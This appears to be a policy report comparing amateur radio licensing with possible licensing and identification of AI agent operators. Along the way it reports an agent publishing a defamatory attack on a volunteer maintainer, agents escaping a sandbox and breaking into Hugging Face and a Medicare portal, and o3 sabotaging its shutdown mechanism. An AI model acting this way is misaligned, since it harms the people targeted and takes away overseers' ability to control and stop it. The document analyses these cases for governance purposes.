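# Licensing and identifying the operators of AI agents on the model of amateur radio

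## AI agents, their operators and the argument for licensing

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, posting, paying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Anyone with a computer can run one without passing a test or giving a name. Amateur radio also lets private individuals use powerful equipment on a shared medium, but under stricter rules. A government examines applicants, gives those who pass a licence and a call sign, and holds them responsible for what their stations transmit. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed parts of such a scheme for AI agents, mostly identifiers and registries. Nobody seems to have proposed all of it, so the comparison with radio is a way of analysing the problem, not an established position.

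### The MJ Rathbun case

On February 10, 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun used the code-hosting site GitHub to submit a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Benchmarks suggested a speed gain of about 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries to Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The project accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it, and Shambaugh had written up this task as an exercise for beginners.

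The next day the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words headed "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his record of contributions for signs of hypocrisy, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog rather than his account.

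Nobody could tell who had started the AI agent described in The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). According to the article, GitHub lets people open a "machine account" with a valid email address if they take responsibility for what the account does. GitHub does not specify whether the account holder must answer inquiries. The Register wrote to the agent's address and received no reply.

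Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account. The operator described the project as a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program, inside a virtual machine that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did, and supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the anger over the blog post, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and never explained why the agent kept running for six more days. The operator's apology, quoted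 in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

Shambaugh's evidence that the agent acted autonomously is circumstantial, but there is a fair amount of it. GitHub records show the account active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that stretch. Posts of about a thousand words followed one another too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand. They read like a language model's prose, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent later apologised and attacked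 nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. Its standing instructions were in SOUL.md, a plain-English file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The file contained no order to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Shambaugh cannot tell how much of it the operator wrote, since OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own SOUL.md.

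He bases the 20% on the fact that nobody can verify the operator's story, that the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours, and that nobody outside has seen the operator's logs. He bases the 5% partly on a Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a discussion forum for agents.

These are Shambaugh's own estimates, and he was the target. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the information online gave no way of knowing whether a person had directed the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but noted that a person could easily prompt it while staying in full control. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people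 suppose, because targeted harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. It matters a good deal for licensing, because an exam might teach a careless operator something but wouldn't help with a malicious one, who already knows what the agent is going to do.

### What it takes to run an agent

Definitions of agents differ mostly in wording. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, because agents also act on outside systems such as a flight-booking site. It also distinguishes them from traditional software, which cannot adapt to vague instructions as agents can. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), an agent arranging a trip can compare prices against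 the user's stored preferences, then buy the tickets with saved payment details. The agent chooses the steps toward the user's goal, and systems vary in how much they do before checking back with the user.

An AI agent runs in a loop. A program sends a language model the task, the standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names the next action, such as opening a page or running a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or someone stops the program.

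Operators have little to do. They install the program or sign up for a hosted one, connect it to a model, and give it a task and the logins it needs. The model can be a commercial one that the operator pays to use over the internet, or an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without further involvement from the developer. Timers then start the agent at set hours. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to create and manage its own timers. Shambaugh found that OpenClaw required nothing of a person setting up an agent on their own machine, and that Moltbook required only an unverified account on the social network X.

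The number of AI agents in use is hard to establish. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives 770,000 agents on Moltbook within days of its launch in January 2026 and more than 2.8 million by early March, though the Tsinghua estimate is a reason to discount their activity there. Businesses also run agents, often inside software they already pay for, such as Microsoft 365. In August, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cited a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. The figure for non-human traffic also includes older, simpler bots.

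A single request may also involve more than one agent. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits the user's request and passes the parts to specialised agents, often from different companies.

### Operators, developers, intermediaries and counterparties

The operator of an AI agent is the person or organisation that sets it running, gives it its task and access, and can stop it. The developer trained the model or wrote the agent software. An intermediary is a business that the agent depends on and that can refuse it service, such as a model provider, web host, platform or payment company. The counterparty is the person, website or service that the agent deals with.

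In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator was the anonymous experimenter, and the developers were the makers of OpenClaw and the various models. GitHub, the email service and the companies that supplied the models were intermediaries. Shambaugh and his project were the counterparty. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database lists OpenClaw and Moltbook as developers but the deployer as "unknown", so knowing who made the software did not identify the person running it.

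One company can fill several of these roles. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), OpenAI had both built the models and set them running. The terms for these roles also vary. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, write of developers, deployers and users, while other lawyers refer to an agent's "principal". The terms "deployer", "user" and "principal" all overlap with "operator" but don't always mean the same person.

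### Four demands that people run together

Shambaugh asks for "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", and wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them. Calls for accountability like this one often combine four separate demands, and an agent can meet one while failing the others.

The mildest requirement is that an agent disclose that it is an AI. Willison gives an everyday reason for it when he complains that reply bots on the social network Bluesky trick him into answering questions no human asked. MJ Rathbun more or less met this requirement. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an OpenClaw agent, but that did not help him find a responsible person. Journalism has a similar case in "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a piece by Alberto Puliafito on how the persona lost its doctorate and became an "AI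 Research Agent", still with no responsible person named.

An identifier distinguishes one agent from another and may lead to its operator. Maintainers of other projects could recognise an agent by its GitHub username, crabby-rathbun, but the username led only to an email address. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates these two functions. "Thin" identification ties every action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts agents into persistent units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves. Licensing operators depends on thin identification.

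Registration records the operator or the agent without testing competence. The record makes it possible to find someone from a username. Hadfield and colleagues liken their design to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets a registry trace the vehicle when there is cause. Legislators have also begun to address agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) discusses a draft bill from June 2026.

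Licensing goes further than registration, because it forbids people to run an agent, or certain kinds of agent, without permission. The authority usually grants permission after a test and can withdraw it from a careless operator, who under registration alone would stay on the register. Neither Shambaugh's list nor the design from Hadfield and colleagues includes licensing. Hadfield and colleagues stress that their design would need no new legislation or government body, whereas a compulsory licence would need both a law and someone to administer it.

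The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that workshop participants saw value in assigning responsibility for damage in advance, for instance through strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was at fault. A legislature could do that without licensing anyone, but the victim would still have to find the defendant.

### The argument in five premises

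The argument for licensing operators runs as follows:

1. People often cannot trace harm by agents to a person.
2. Operators' ignorance or carelessness causes much of that harm.
3. Exams and identification would change operators' conduct, or would give victims redress.
4. The cost to honest users is acceptable.
5. Authorities can enforce the rules on enough operators.

If all five hold, governments have good reason to license the people and companies that run at least some agents.

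The claim about tracing has wide support among people who write about agents. Shah (2026) says that when an agent harms someone, "responsibility scatters". Arbel and colleagues illustrate the worry with a fictional story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an agent improve a slow internet connection and the agent enlists others from several companies. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist by then, and nobody admits responsibility for the one that approved the routing. Few real cases have been documented. In November 2026 J. Nathan Matias was still asking publicly whether anyone collected examples of agents involved in harassment, and expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common (Matias, 2026). Investigators did trace the Hugging Face agents to OpenAI, but Hadfield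 and colleagues worry more about an operator who covers their tracks, or an agent with no human principal.

Careless operators are not the only possible cause of harm by AI agents. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* points out that there are often many stages at which someone could have prevented a harm. In the MJ Rathbun case, an operator most likely gave an agent a combative character, or let it develop one, and then barely monitored it. But the models also wrote text they might have refused to write, and OpenClaw let the agent revise its own instructions. The argument for licensing assumes that operators are responsible for a large share of the harm, and that more knowledge or care would have reduced that share.

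The third premise would hold if better-trained operators caused less harm, or if operators whom victims could find had to repair the harm they caused. Shambaugh saw an example of the second possibility within days. The news site Ars Technica covered his story with quotations that an AI tool had made up, and because the site and its reporter were identifiable and had reputations to lose, they retracted the article and apologised. The agent's operator faced no such pressure. Identifying operators may not be enough, though. Lee and colleagues ask whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by saying that the machine acted on its own. Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding humans accountable will suffice once agents routinely make decisions that no human reviews.

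Whether the burden of licensing is acceptable depends on whom the rules cover. A scheme for agents that move large sums would burden the public less than one that examines everyone who uses a scheduling assistant. Identifying operators has drawbacks even without an exam. Hadfield and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information about operators, and that people who don't use agents may have to keep proving that they are human.

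Enforcement must reach enough operators to be effective, but it can miss some. Shambaugh stresses that no central actor can shut down OpenClaw agents, because they run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Yet the agent that attacked him used a GitHub account and got at least some of its models from commercial suppliers, and any of those businesses could have asked who operated it.

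The milder demands need fewer premises. The case for disclosure assumes nothing about tracing or operators' competence. The case for a registered identifier assumes that harm is hard to trace and that tracing it leads to redress, but it would hold even if every operator were an expert. Only the case for an exam needs the premise about ignorance and carelessness, so someone can reject that premise and still want agents to carry call signs.

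## How amateur radio licenses and identifies its operators

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses amateur radio under the rules in eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service*, a section of the online edition of federal regulations. The rules define amateurs as people who use radio "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest", to train themselves, experiment and talk to one another. Amateurs may transmit with up to 1,500 watts, and some signals cross oceans.

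The FCC mostly regulates the amateur operator rather than the transmitter. According to the FCC, amateurs design, build, modify and repair their own stations, and its equipment approval programme generally doesn't apply to those stations, although manufacturers of add-on power amplifiers do need approval. This freedom is one reason to compare amateurs with the operators of AI agents, who also assemble their systems from available parts and change them whenever they like.

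### Classes and exams

New licences come in three classes. The FCC no longer issues two older ones, Novice and Advanced, but current holders may keep them. An applicant for a higher class must also have passed the exams for the classes below it.

| Class | Exam | Pass mark | Main privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions | 26 | All amateur bands above 50 MHz, plus four short-wave segments at up to 200 watts, mostly for Morse code |
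| General | 35 further questions | 26 | Most of the short-wave frequencies open to amateurs |
| Amateur Extra | 50 further questions | 37 | All amateur frequencies |

The license classes differ most on short wave, where signals travel furthest. In the 20-metre band, a Technician may not transmit, a General licensee may use 250 of its 350 kHz, and an Extra licensee may use the whole band. Beginners therefore start on frequencies where their mistakes affect fewer people.

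Each exam draws its questions from a public pool at least ten times as long as the exam itself, so a Technician candidate can read all of the 350 or more possible questions beforehand. The FCC wants the exam to prove that a candidate has the skills to run a station, but someone with a good memory could pass without understanding much.

Volunteers run the exams. At least three examiners supervise each session, and each must be 18 or older, hold a licence of a high enough class and never have had a licence suspended or revoked. They may not examine their relatives or take payment beyond their expenses. Amateur organisations that have a written agreement with the FCC accredit the examiners, maintain the question pools and check the results. The FCC can order anyone to retake an exam and can cancel the licence of a person who fails or doesn't turn up. This system gives the government national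 testing at little cost, but it depends on enough licensees volunteering their time.

### The call sign and the register

Someone who passes the exam may transmit only once their licence appears in the FCC's database. The licence carries a unique call sign, which the FCC assigns from a sequence for the holder's region and class. A licensee who wants a different call sign can submit a list of up to 25 choices.

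Each person may hold only one personal licence. It normally lasts ten years, and the holder can renew it without another exam. The application fee is low. ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026) reports that an FCC order of December 3 will raise it from $35 to $45 once the order takes effect. ARRL is the national association for amateur radio, and its website lets visitors search for licensees by name or call sign.

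The licence must show the holder's correct name, mailing address and email address. The FCC may revoke or suspend the licence if its messages bounce because the licensee gave a wrong email address. In February 2026 the FCC tightened the rules for a second record, the registration that everyone needs before applying for a licence. ARRL West Texas' *Is your FRN up to date??* explains that licensees must now correct their contact details there within ten business days of a change, where previously they had no fixed deadline. They must update the licence record separately. According to *Keep Your FRN Information Up to Date*, the fine of $1,000 a day for late updates applies only to companies that file in a database on robocalls, though some people thought they would face it too.

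The FCC and GitHub both require an email address. An amateur who stops receiving the FCC's mail can lose the right to transmit, but MJ Rathbun's operator could ignore the address given to GitHub. However, the register exposes licensees' addresses to strangers.

### Identification on the air

Under section 97.119, a station must transmit its call sign at the end of each communication and at least every ten minutes during one, on the channel it is using. The purpose is to let anyone who receives the signal know its source. The operator can give the call sign by voice in English, in Morse code, or in the digital or image format of the transmission. An automatic device that sends it in Morse may go no faster than 20 words a minute, so that people can follow it. No station may send unidentified signals or use someone else's call sign.

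Suppose a General licensee in Ohio, with the invented call sign KE8XAB, wants to talk to whoever is listening. She tunes to 14.250 MHz and checks that nobody is using it, because no amateur owns a frequency and all must cooperate in choosing channels. She then makes a short general call that includes her call sign, so people know whom they are answering. W5XCD, in Texas, replies with his own. They talk for 25 minutes, and each must give their call sign at least twice during the conversation and once more when they sign off.

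During a conversation, one operator can look up the other's call sign in the license database. A licensed operator may let an unlicensed person talk over the radio, provided that the operator stays and supervises. If a station's signal spills over onto the next channel, a listener who hears it can tell whose station needs fixing.

A call sign does not prove who is transmitting. Anyone can use someone else's, and no technical check prevents it. The identification rule works when most operators obey it and when listeners notice an unfamiliar voice or a signal from the wrong direction.

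A rule about how often an agent must identify itself would have added nothing in the MJ Rathbun case. The agent's username already appeared beside everything it posted on GitHub, but Shambaugh had no register in which to look up that username.

### Stations with nobody at the key

Amateurs have long run stations that transmit unattended, and Part 97 covers them. Every transmitting station must have a control operator, the licensed person responsible for what it sends. If that person isn't the station's licensee, both are equally responsible. The FCC presumes that the licensee is the control operator unless the station's records show otherwise. The control operator must keep the station operating properly, whatever method they use to control it.

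The eCFR text describes three forms of control. Under local control, the operator works the equipment directly. Under remote control, the operator works it through a radio link, a cable or another telecommunication service, and must be at the controls while the station transmits. A remotely controlled station on the ground needs a safeguard that ends its transmission within three minutes if the link fails, protection against unauthorised use, and a label with the name, address and telephone number of the licensee and a control operator.

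A station under automatic control uses devices and procedures to stay within the rules, so nobody has to be at the controls. The FCC allows this only for certain kinds of station, including beacons, which send signals for studying how radio waves travel, and repeaters, which retransmit other stations' signals to extend their range. If an FCC regional director notifies the licensee that an automatic station is transmitting improperly or causing harmful interference, automatic control must stop and may not resume without the director's approval.

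Automatic data stations are probably the closest thing in amateur radio to an AI agent. They may transmit freely on the bands above 50 MHz and in some narrow segments of shortwave. On most other frequencies open to data, an automatic station may only respond to a station that a person is controlling, locally or remotely, and its signal must be no more than 500 Hz wide. A similar rule for agents would let an unattended agent answer people almost anywhere but limit where it could approach them first. MJ Rathbun approached matplotlib unasked, so under such a rule its operator would have had to supervise it or keep it to projects that welcome agents.

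Part 97 also divides responsibility when a message passes through several stations. The control operator of a repeater isn't accountable for unlawful messages that it retransmits inadvertently. In a message forwarding system, where stations pass messages along a chain, the control operator of the station that originated a message is primarily accountable for it. Control operators further along the chain must stop forwarding unlawful messages once they know about them. The control operator of the first forwarding station must also either authenticate the station that sent it the message or accept accountability for any violation in it.

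This last rule would translate well to the internet. The first intermediary to give an agent access, perhaps a model provider or a platform, could choose either to check who operates the agent or to answer for what it does. That would give businesses a reason to identify operators without requiring all of them to. The intermediary doing the check would also already have a relationship with the operator.

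An automatic station may carry messages for other people as text or data but not as speech. If an unlicensed person takes part in a conversation, the control operator must be present and supervise continuously. The FCC bars people whose licences it has revoked from taking part, which prevents them from getting back on the air through a friend's station.

Part 97's rules for unattended stations show how to hold a person responsible for a machine that transmits alone, but they can guide a policy on agents only to a limited extent because the FCC wrote them for machines that make very few decisions. A repeater retransmits what it receives, and a beacon sends much the same signal all day, so their owners can predict what the equipment will do and can build in a timer or a filter to keep it lawful. An agent composes new messages and chooses new actions, and nobody yet has devices and procedures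 that reliably keep it within the rules.

### Limits on use

Amateurs are free to build and experiment, but the rules restrict what they may send. They may not transmit for payment or on behalf of an employer, with narrow exceptions such as emergency drills and classroom teaching. They may tell other amateurs that they have radio equipment for sale, but not regularly. They may not broadcast to the general public, send false messages or help anyone commit a crime.

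Amateurs may not encode messages to hide their meaning, except when sending control signals to satellites, because otherwise a stranger could take over the satellite. They can use digital codes if they have documented the technique publicly, and some other codes on higher frequencies as long as they aren't trying to conceal anything. An FCC regional director can require a station that uses one of these other codes to keep a record of everything it sends, in a form that someone can convert back to the original.

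Together, these limits let amateurs do much of the policing themselves. Anyone with a suitable receiver can hear a station's transmissions, understand them and find out who is responsible. Most problems are technical, and the person causing one may not know about it until somebody tells them. Amateurs also appoint frequency coordinators, who recommend channels for repeaters. If two repeaters interfere with each other and only one follows a coordinator's recommendation, the licensee of the other is primarily responsible for resolving the interference. Volunteer monitors and the FCC, which can impose fines, step in when this informal system fails.

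The ban on business use also helps, because commercial users would have reasons to crowd the amateur bands and to hide what they were sending. Nobody can make money by filling the bands with advertising, and a company that wants to use radio has to use another service.

### Why governments license amateurs

Licensing addresses a physical problem, which is that two stations transmitting on the same frequency can make each other unreadable, and the person receiving them often can't do much about it. The usable spectrum is limited, and amateurs share many of their bands with others who have priority. In the United States, for example, they must not interfere with government radar around 430 MHz or with mobile radio users near Buffalo, Cleveland and Detroit on part of the same band. The main case for an exam is that an amateur who doesn't know such rules could interfere with these users without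 meaning to.

The Radio Regulations, an international treaty, require amateur stations to identify themselves and prohibit misleading identities. Ofcom's *Amateur Radio Licence* (2017), a guide from the UK's communications regulator, explains that amateur signals have global reach, so a foreign station or authority that suffers interference must be able to tell where it comes from. The International Telecommunication Union allocates blocks of call signs to each country, so the first characters of a call sign show which government to contact. The treaty also requires governments to verify that would-be amateurs have the necessary operational and technical qualifications.

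Countries have considerable freedom within these obligations. The FCC's changes to Part 97 in February 2026 were minor. ARRL's *Obsolete Part 97 Rules to be Deleted February 10, 2026* lists four deleted provisions, each obsolete or duplicative. Ofcom has gone much further. Many of the British rules dated from the end of the Second World War, and Ofcom undertook in *Updating the amateur radio licensing framework* (2023) to keep only the minimum restrictions needed to prevent harmful interference and meet its other duties.

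The new conditions took effect in February 2024 and covered more than 100,000 licences. Ofcom's *General notice of decision to vary amateur radio licences* (2024) lists the changes:

- Power limits rose from 10 to 25 watts for the lowest of the three classes, from 50 to 100 for the middle one and from 400 to 1,000 for the highest, though not on every band.
- Holders of the lowest class may build their own equipment.
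- Licensees of every class may control their stations over the internet, which only the highest class could do before.
- Many low-power beacons and repeaters no longer need individual permission.
- An unlicensed person may use a station under the licensee's direct supervision.

Some amateurs worried that beginners would supervise other beginners and teach them bad habits. Ofcom replied that the licensee remains answerable and can lose the licence, be fined or be prosecuted. The British rule on identification is looser than the American one. Ofcom's *Amateur Radio Wireless Telegraphy Licence Conditions Booklet* (2024) requires stations to give their call sign "as frequently as is practicable", with no fixed interval, though they must be identifiable at all times.

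Ofcom decided that each person should have only one personal licence, so that every station has a unique identity. About 22% of respondents to the proposal objected. Some used a second call sign for training or experiments and didn't want a mistake to tarnish their main one. This shows that a call sign can carry a reputation that people care about, and that some will keep a spare if the rules allow it. Ofcom went ahead, and RSGB's *Ofcom implements Phases 2 and 3 of the amateur radio licence review* (2025) reports that applying for a higher licence now automatically triggers the loss of the lower one.

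British licences don't expire, but Ofcom may revoke one if the holder hasn't updated or confirmed their contact details in five years. Licensees must also be able to shut down unattended equipment promptly, and within two hours of Ofcom's request for repeaters and beacons. The draft had required operators of remotely controlled stations to be able to stop them "immediately", but Ofcom changed the wording after volunteers who provide emergency communications pointed out that this isn't always possible.

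Ofcom dropped many rules about how amateurs operate but kept the register, the call sign, the responsible licensee and the power to shut down a station. A government could similarly place few restrictions on what AI agents do while setting firm rules about who is responsible for them. The British example is weaker support for dropping the exam, because Ofcom kept that too.

### The conditions behind the scheme

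The comparison with AI agents is this report's own analysis, so the conditions below come from the radio rules and the reasons for them, not from a published proposal. Few of these conditions apply unchanged to the internet.

1. *A responsible person can stop the station.* This mostly holds for agents. An operator can usually end the program or cut off its access to a model, but has to be paying attention. MJ Rathbun's operator let it run for six days after the attack.

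2. *One person's use gets in the way of other people's.* This holds in part. Agents don't compete for frequencies, and companies can add network capacity in a way that nobody can add spectrum. But the people who deal with agents have limited time, and volunteers like Shambaugh have to review whatever agents submit.

3. *Safe operation takes knowledge that an exam can test.* It's unclear whether this is true of agents. The physics of interference doesn't change, so a radio amateur's knowledge lasts. Agent software and the models behind it change within months, and an operator can set up an agent while knowing very little about either.

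4. *Each station has a call sign that leads to one person.* Agents generally have nothing like this at present, though governments or platforms could introduce it. They would have to decide what counts as one agent, since an operator can start hundreds and some agents can start others.

5. *The station is a physical object in a particular place.* This fails for agents. An FCC representative can ask to inspect a transmitter, and investigators can trace its signal to a building. An operator can run an agent on a rented server abroad, copy it and move it elsewhere in minutes.

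6. *Other users can hear violations.* This holds only where agents act in public, as on GitHub. Otherwise a counterparty sees its own dealings with an agent and nothing else. A model provider may see more, but not if the operator switches between several, as MJ Rathbun's did.

7. *Messages are open for anyone to read.* Agents can't meet this condition, and nobody should want them to. They handle passwords, payment details and private correspondence, which need encryption.

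8. *Nobody uses the service to make money.* This is plainly false of agents. Businesses run many of them, and shopping and booking are among their main uses. A scheme for agents would have to cope with commercial pressure that the FCC keeps out of the amateur bands, though businesses are often easier to find than hobbyists and have more to lose.

9. *Licensees value the activity enough to help run it.* Amateurs examine newcomers, coordinate frequencies and warn each other about faults because radio is their hobby. Some open-source developers might do the same for agents. Most people who use an agent to manage their calendar probably wouldn't.

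10. *Governments agree on the basic rules.* No treaty comparable to the Radio Regulations requires agents to identify themselves or allocates their identifiers among countries. A country could still license operators at home, but its residents would continue to meet agents from places that don't.

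## Who counts as the operator of an AI agent

Each amateur radio station has a control operator, by default the licensee, so it is clear who is responsible before the station transmits. AI agents generally have no equivalent. The person who types the request, the business that hosts the agent and the company that trained the model each control part of what the agent does, and they may never have dealt with one another.

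### Candidates and criteria

The operator of an AI agent could be the user, the deploying company, the developer or the host, depending on the criterion. The user gives the agent a task. The deploying company offers the agent to customers or uses it in its own business. The developer also has some control, as does the host, which supplies the computer or service that the agent runs on.

Several parties influence what an AI agent does, though most people would probably look first to whoever set the task. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent encounters while working. Someone who asks an agent to plan a poetry reading hasn't chosen the venue or the guest list, and may not expect it to email strangers.

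Access is a better guide to who the operator is. Whoever provides the logins, payment card and internet connection decides in advance how much damage the agent can easily do. But people can grant access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to real external systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Nobody decided to grant that access, so this criterion has to include whoever should have checked the connection.

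The power to stop the agent comes closest to the control operator's job. It is also central to agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that the principal, the person an agent acts for, can assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship. Several parties may have the power to stop a software agent at once. The user can close the program, the model provider can cancel the account and the host can switch off the server. The agent also has to comply. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

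Profit is a reasonable basis for deciding who should pay for accidents, since a business can spread the cost over its customers. But it is weak evidence of who controls an agent. As far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun's operator made no money, while the companies supplying the models presumably earned fees from the agent's requests without knowing about the blog post.

The best test of who the operator is, is who controls access and has the power to stop the agent. Both can usually be established before anything goes wrong, and both lead to someone who could have prevented the harm. The agent's task matters more when a court has to decide who was at fault.

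### Hard cases

| Case | Who set the task | Who granted access | Who can stop it | Best candidate for operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's self-run agent | Hobbyist | Hobbyist | Hobbyist, and sometimes a model provider | Hobbyist |
| Subscriber's consumer agent | Subscriber, within the company's instructions | Subscriber | Subscriber or company | Company for ordinary use, subscriber for deliberate misuse |
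| Company fleet | Employees | Company | Company | Company, with a named person in charge |
| Agent that copies or hires others | First operator, then the agent itself | Operator of each agent | Operator of each agent | First operator for copies, the supplier for hired agents |
| Agent whose operator has died or left | Former operator | Former operator | Host or model provider | Employer or heirs, then the host once it knows |

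The hobbyist is the easiest case to classify. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, for example, meets every criterion except profit. A model provider could have cut the agent off, but the operator could have switched to another provider. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no provider that could cut the agent off.

With consumer agents, the user and the company share control more evenly. Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora, which the agent books and pays for within an hour. The user chose the task and supplied the card, but the company wrote the standing instructions, chose the model and can change or withdraw the service. The user could hardly foresee the agent sending abusive messages to a hotel that refuses a discount. It makes sense to treat the company as the operator for ordinary requests, and the user as the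 operator if they direct the agent to do harm or deliberately bypass its safeguards.

In amateur radio, an unlicensed person may talk over a station while a control operator supervises. If the company running an AI agent were treated as the control operator, its customers wouldn't need licences. The parallel is loose, because a control operator listens to one conversation, whereas no company's staff can follow millions of them. Whether companies or their customers need licences would strongly affect the size of a licensing scheme. Licensing customers could mean examining millions of people who only want to book a holiday, while licensing companies would involve far fewer applicants, who have far more control over the software.

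When a company runs a fleet of AI agents, an employee may set the task while the IT department grants the access. Treating the company as the operator avoids having to decide whose role was larger, and employers already answer for much of what their staff do. Someone must still be able to act whenever an agent misbehaves, so a rule modelled on amateur radio's control operator would have the company name a person with the authority and the technical means to stop its agents.

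Responsibility is harder to trace when agents start other agents. In the fictional example by Arbel and colleagues about a slow internet connection, the household's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, and some of them consult agents from other companies. The operator of the original should answer for the copies, because they use the access the operator granted. Otherwise anyone could avoid responsibility by telling an agent to copy itself. An agent from another company has its own operator, who chose its model and set its limits. The radio rule for forwarded messages suggests a way to divide responsibility between the two operators, with the first primarily accountable for the request and the second obliged to stop once they know something is wrong.

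That division fails if someone manipulates another person's agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who disables one agent's safeguards and has it start fifteen open-weight agents, which trick another person's agent into breaking into a network. Investigators who traced the agent that broke in would find an innocent person, and they would need records of the whole chain of agents to find the culprit.

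An agent can also keep running after the person who set it up has lost interest or died, because timers keep starting it and a stored card keeps paying the bills. If an employee leaves, the employer can take over the agent. But a private person's heirs may not know that it exists, which leaves only the host and the model provider able to stop it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that someone who hosts an AI program for others must make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. By that standard, a host that receives a serious complaint and can't reach the operator should suspend the agent.

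As a simple precaution, access could lapse unless the operator renews it. This would resemble Ofcom's five-year rule for contact details, but with a much shorter interval, perhaps a few weeks.

### When the operator is an AI company

In several incidents in 2026, the operator was a large AI company running its own model. Such companies are easy to name and find, but the people affected still had to wait for the company to tell them what had happened, which is a separate problem from identifying the operator.

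SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that the break-in at Hugging Face, which had looked like the work of an unknown attacker, came from agents that had escaped an isolated test environment. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a further disclosure, made after OpenAI's role was public, that the agent had also accessed four other public services.

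The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

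OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

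OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government then took over a week more. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that it should have handled its response better. It also named four affected agencies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

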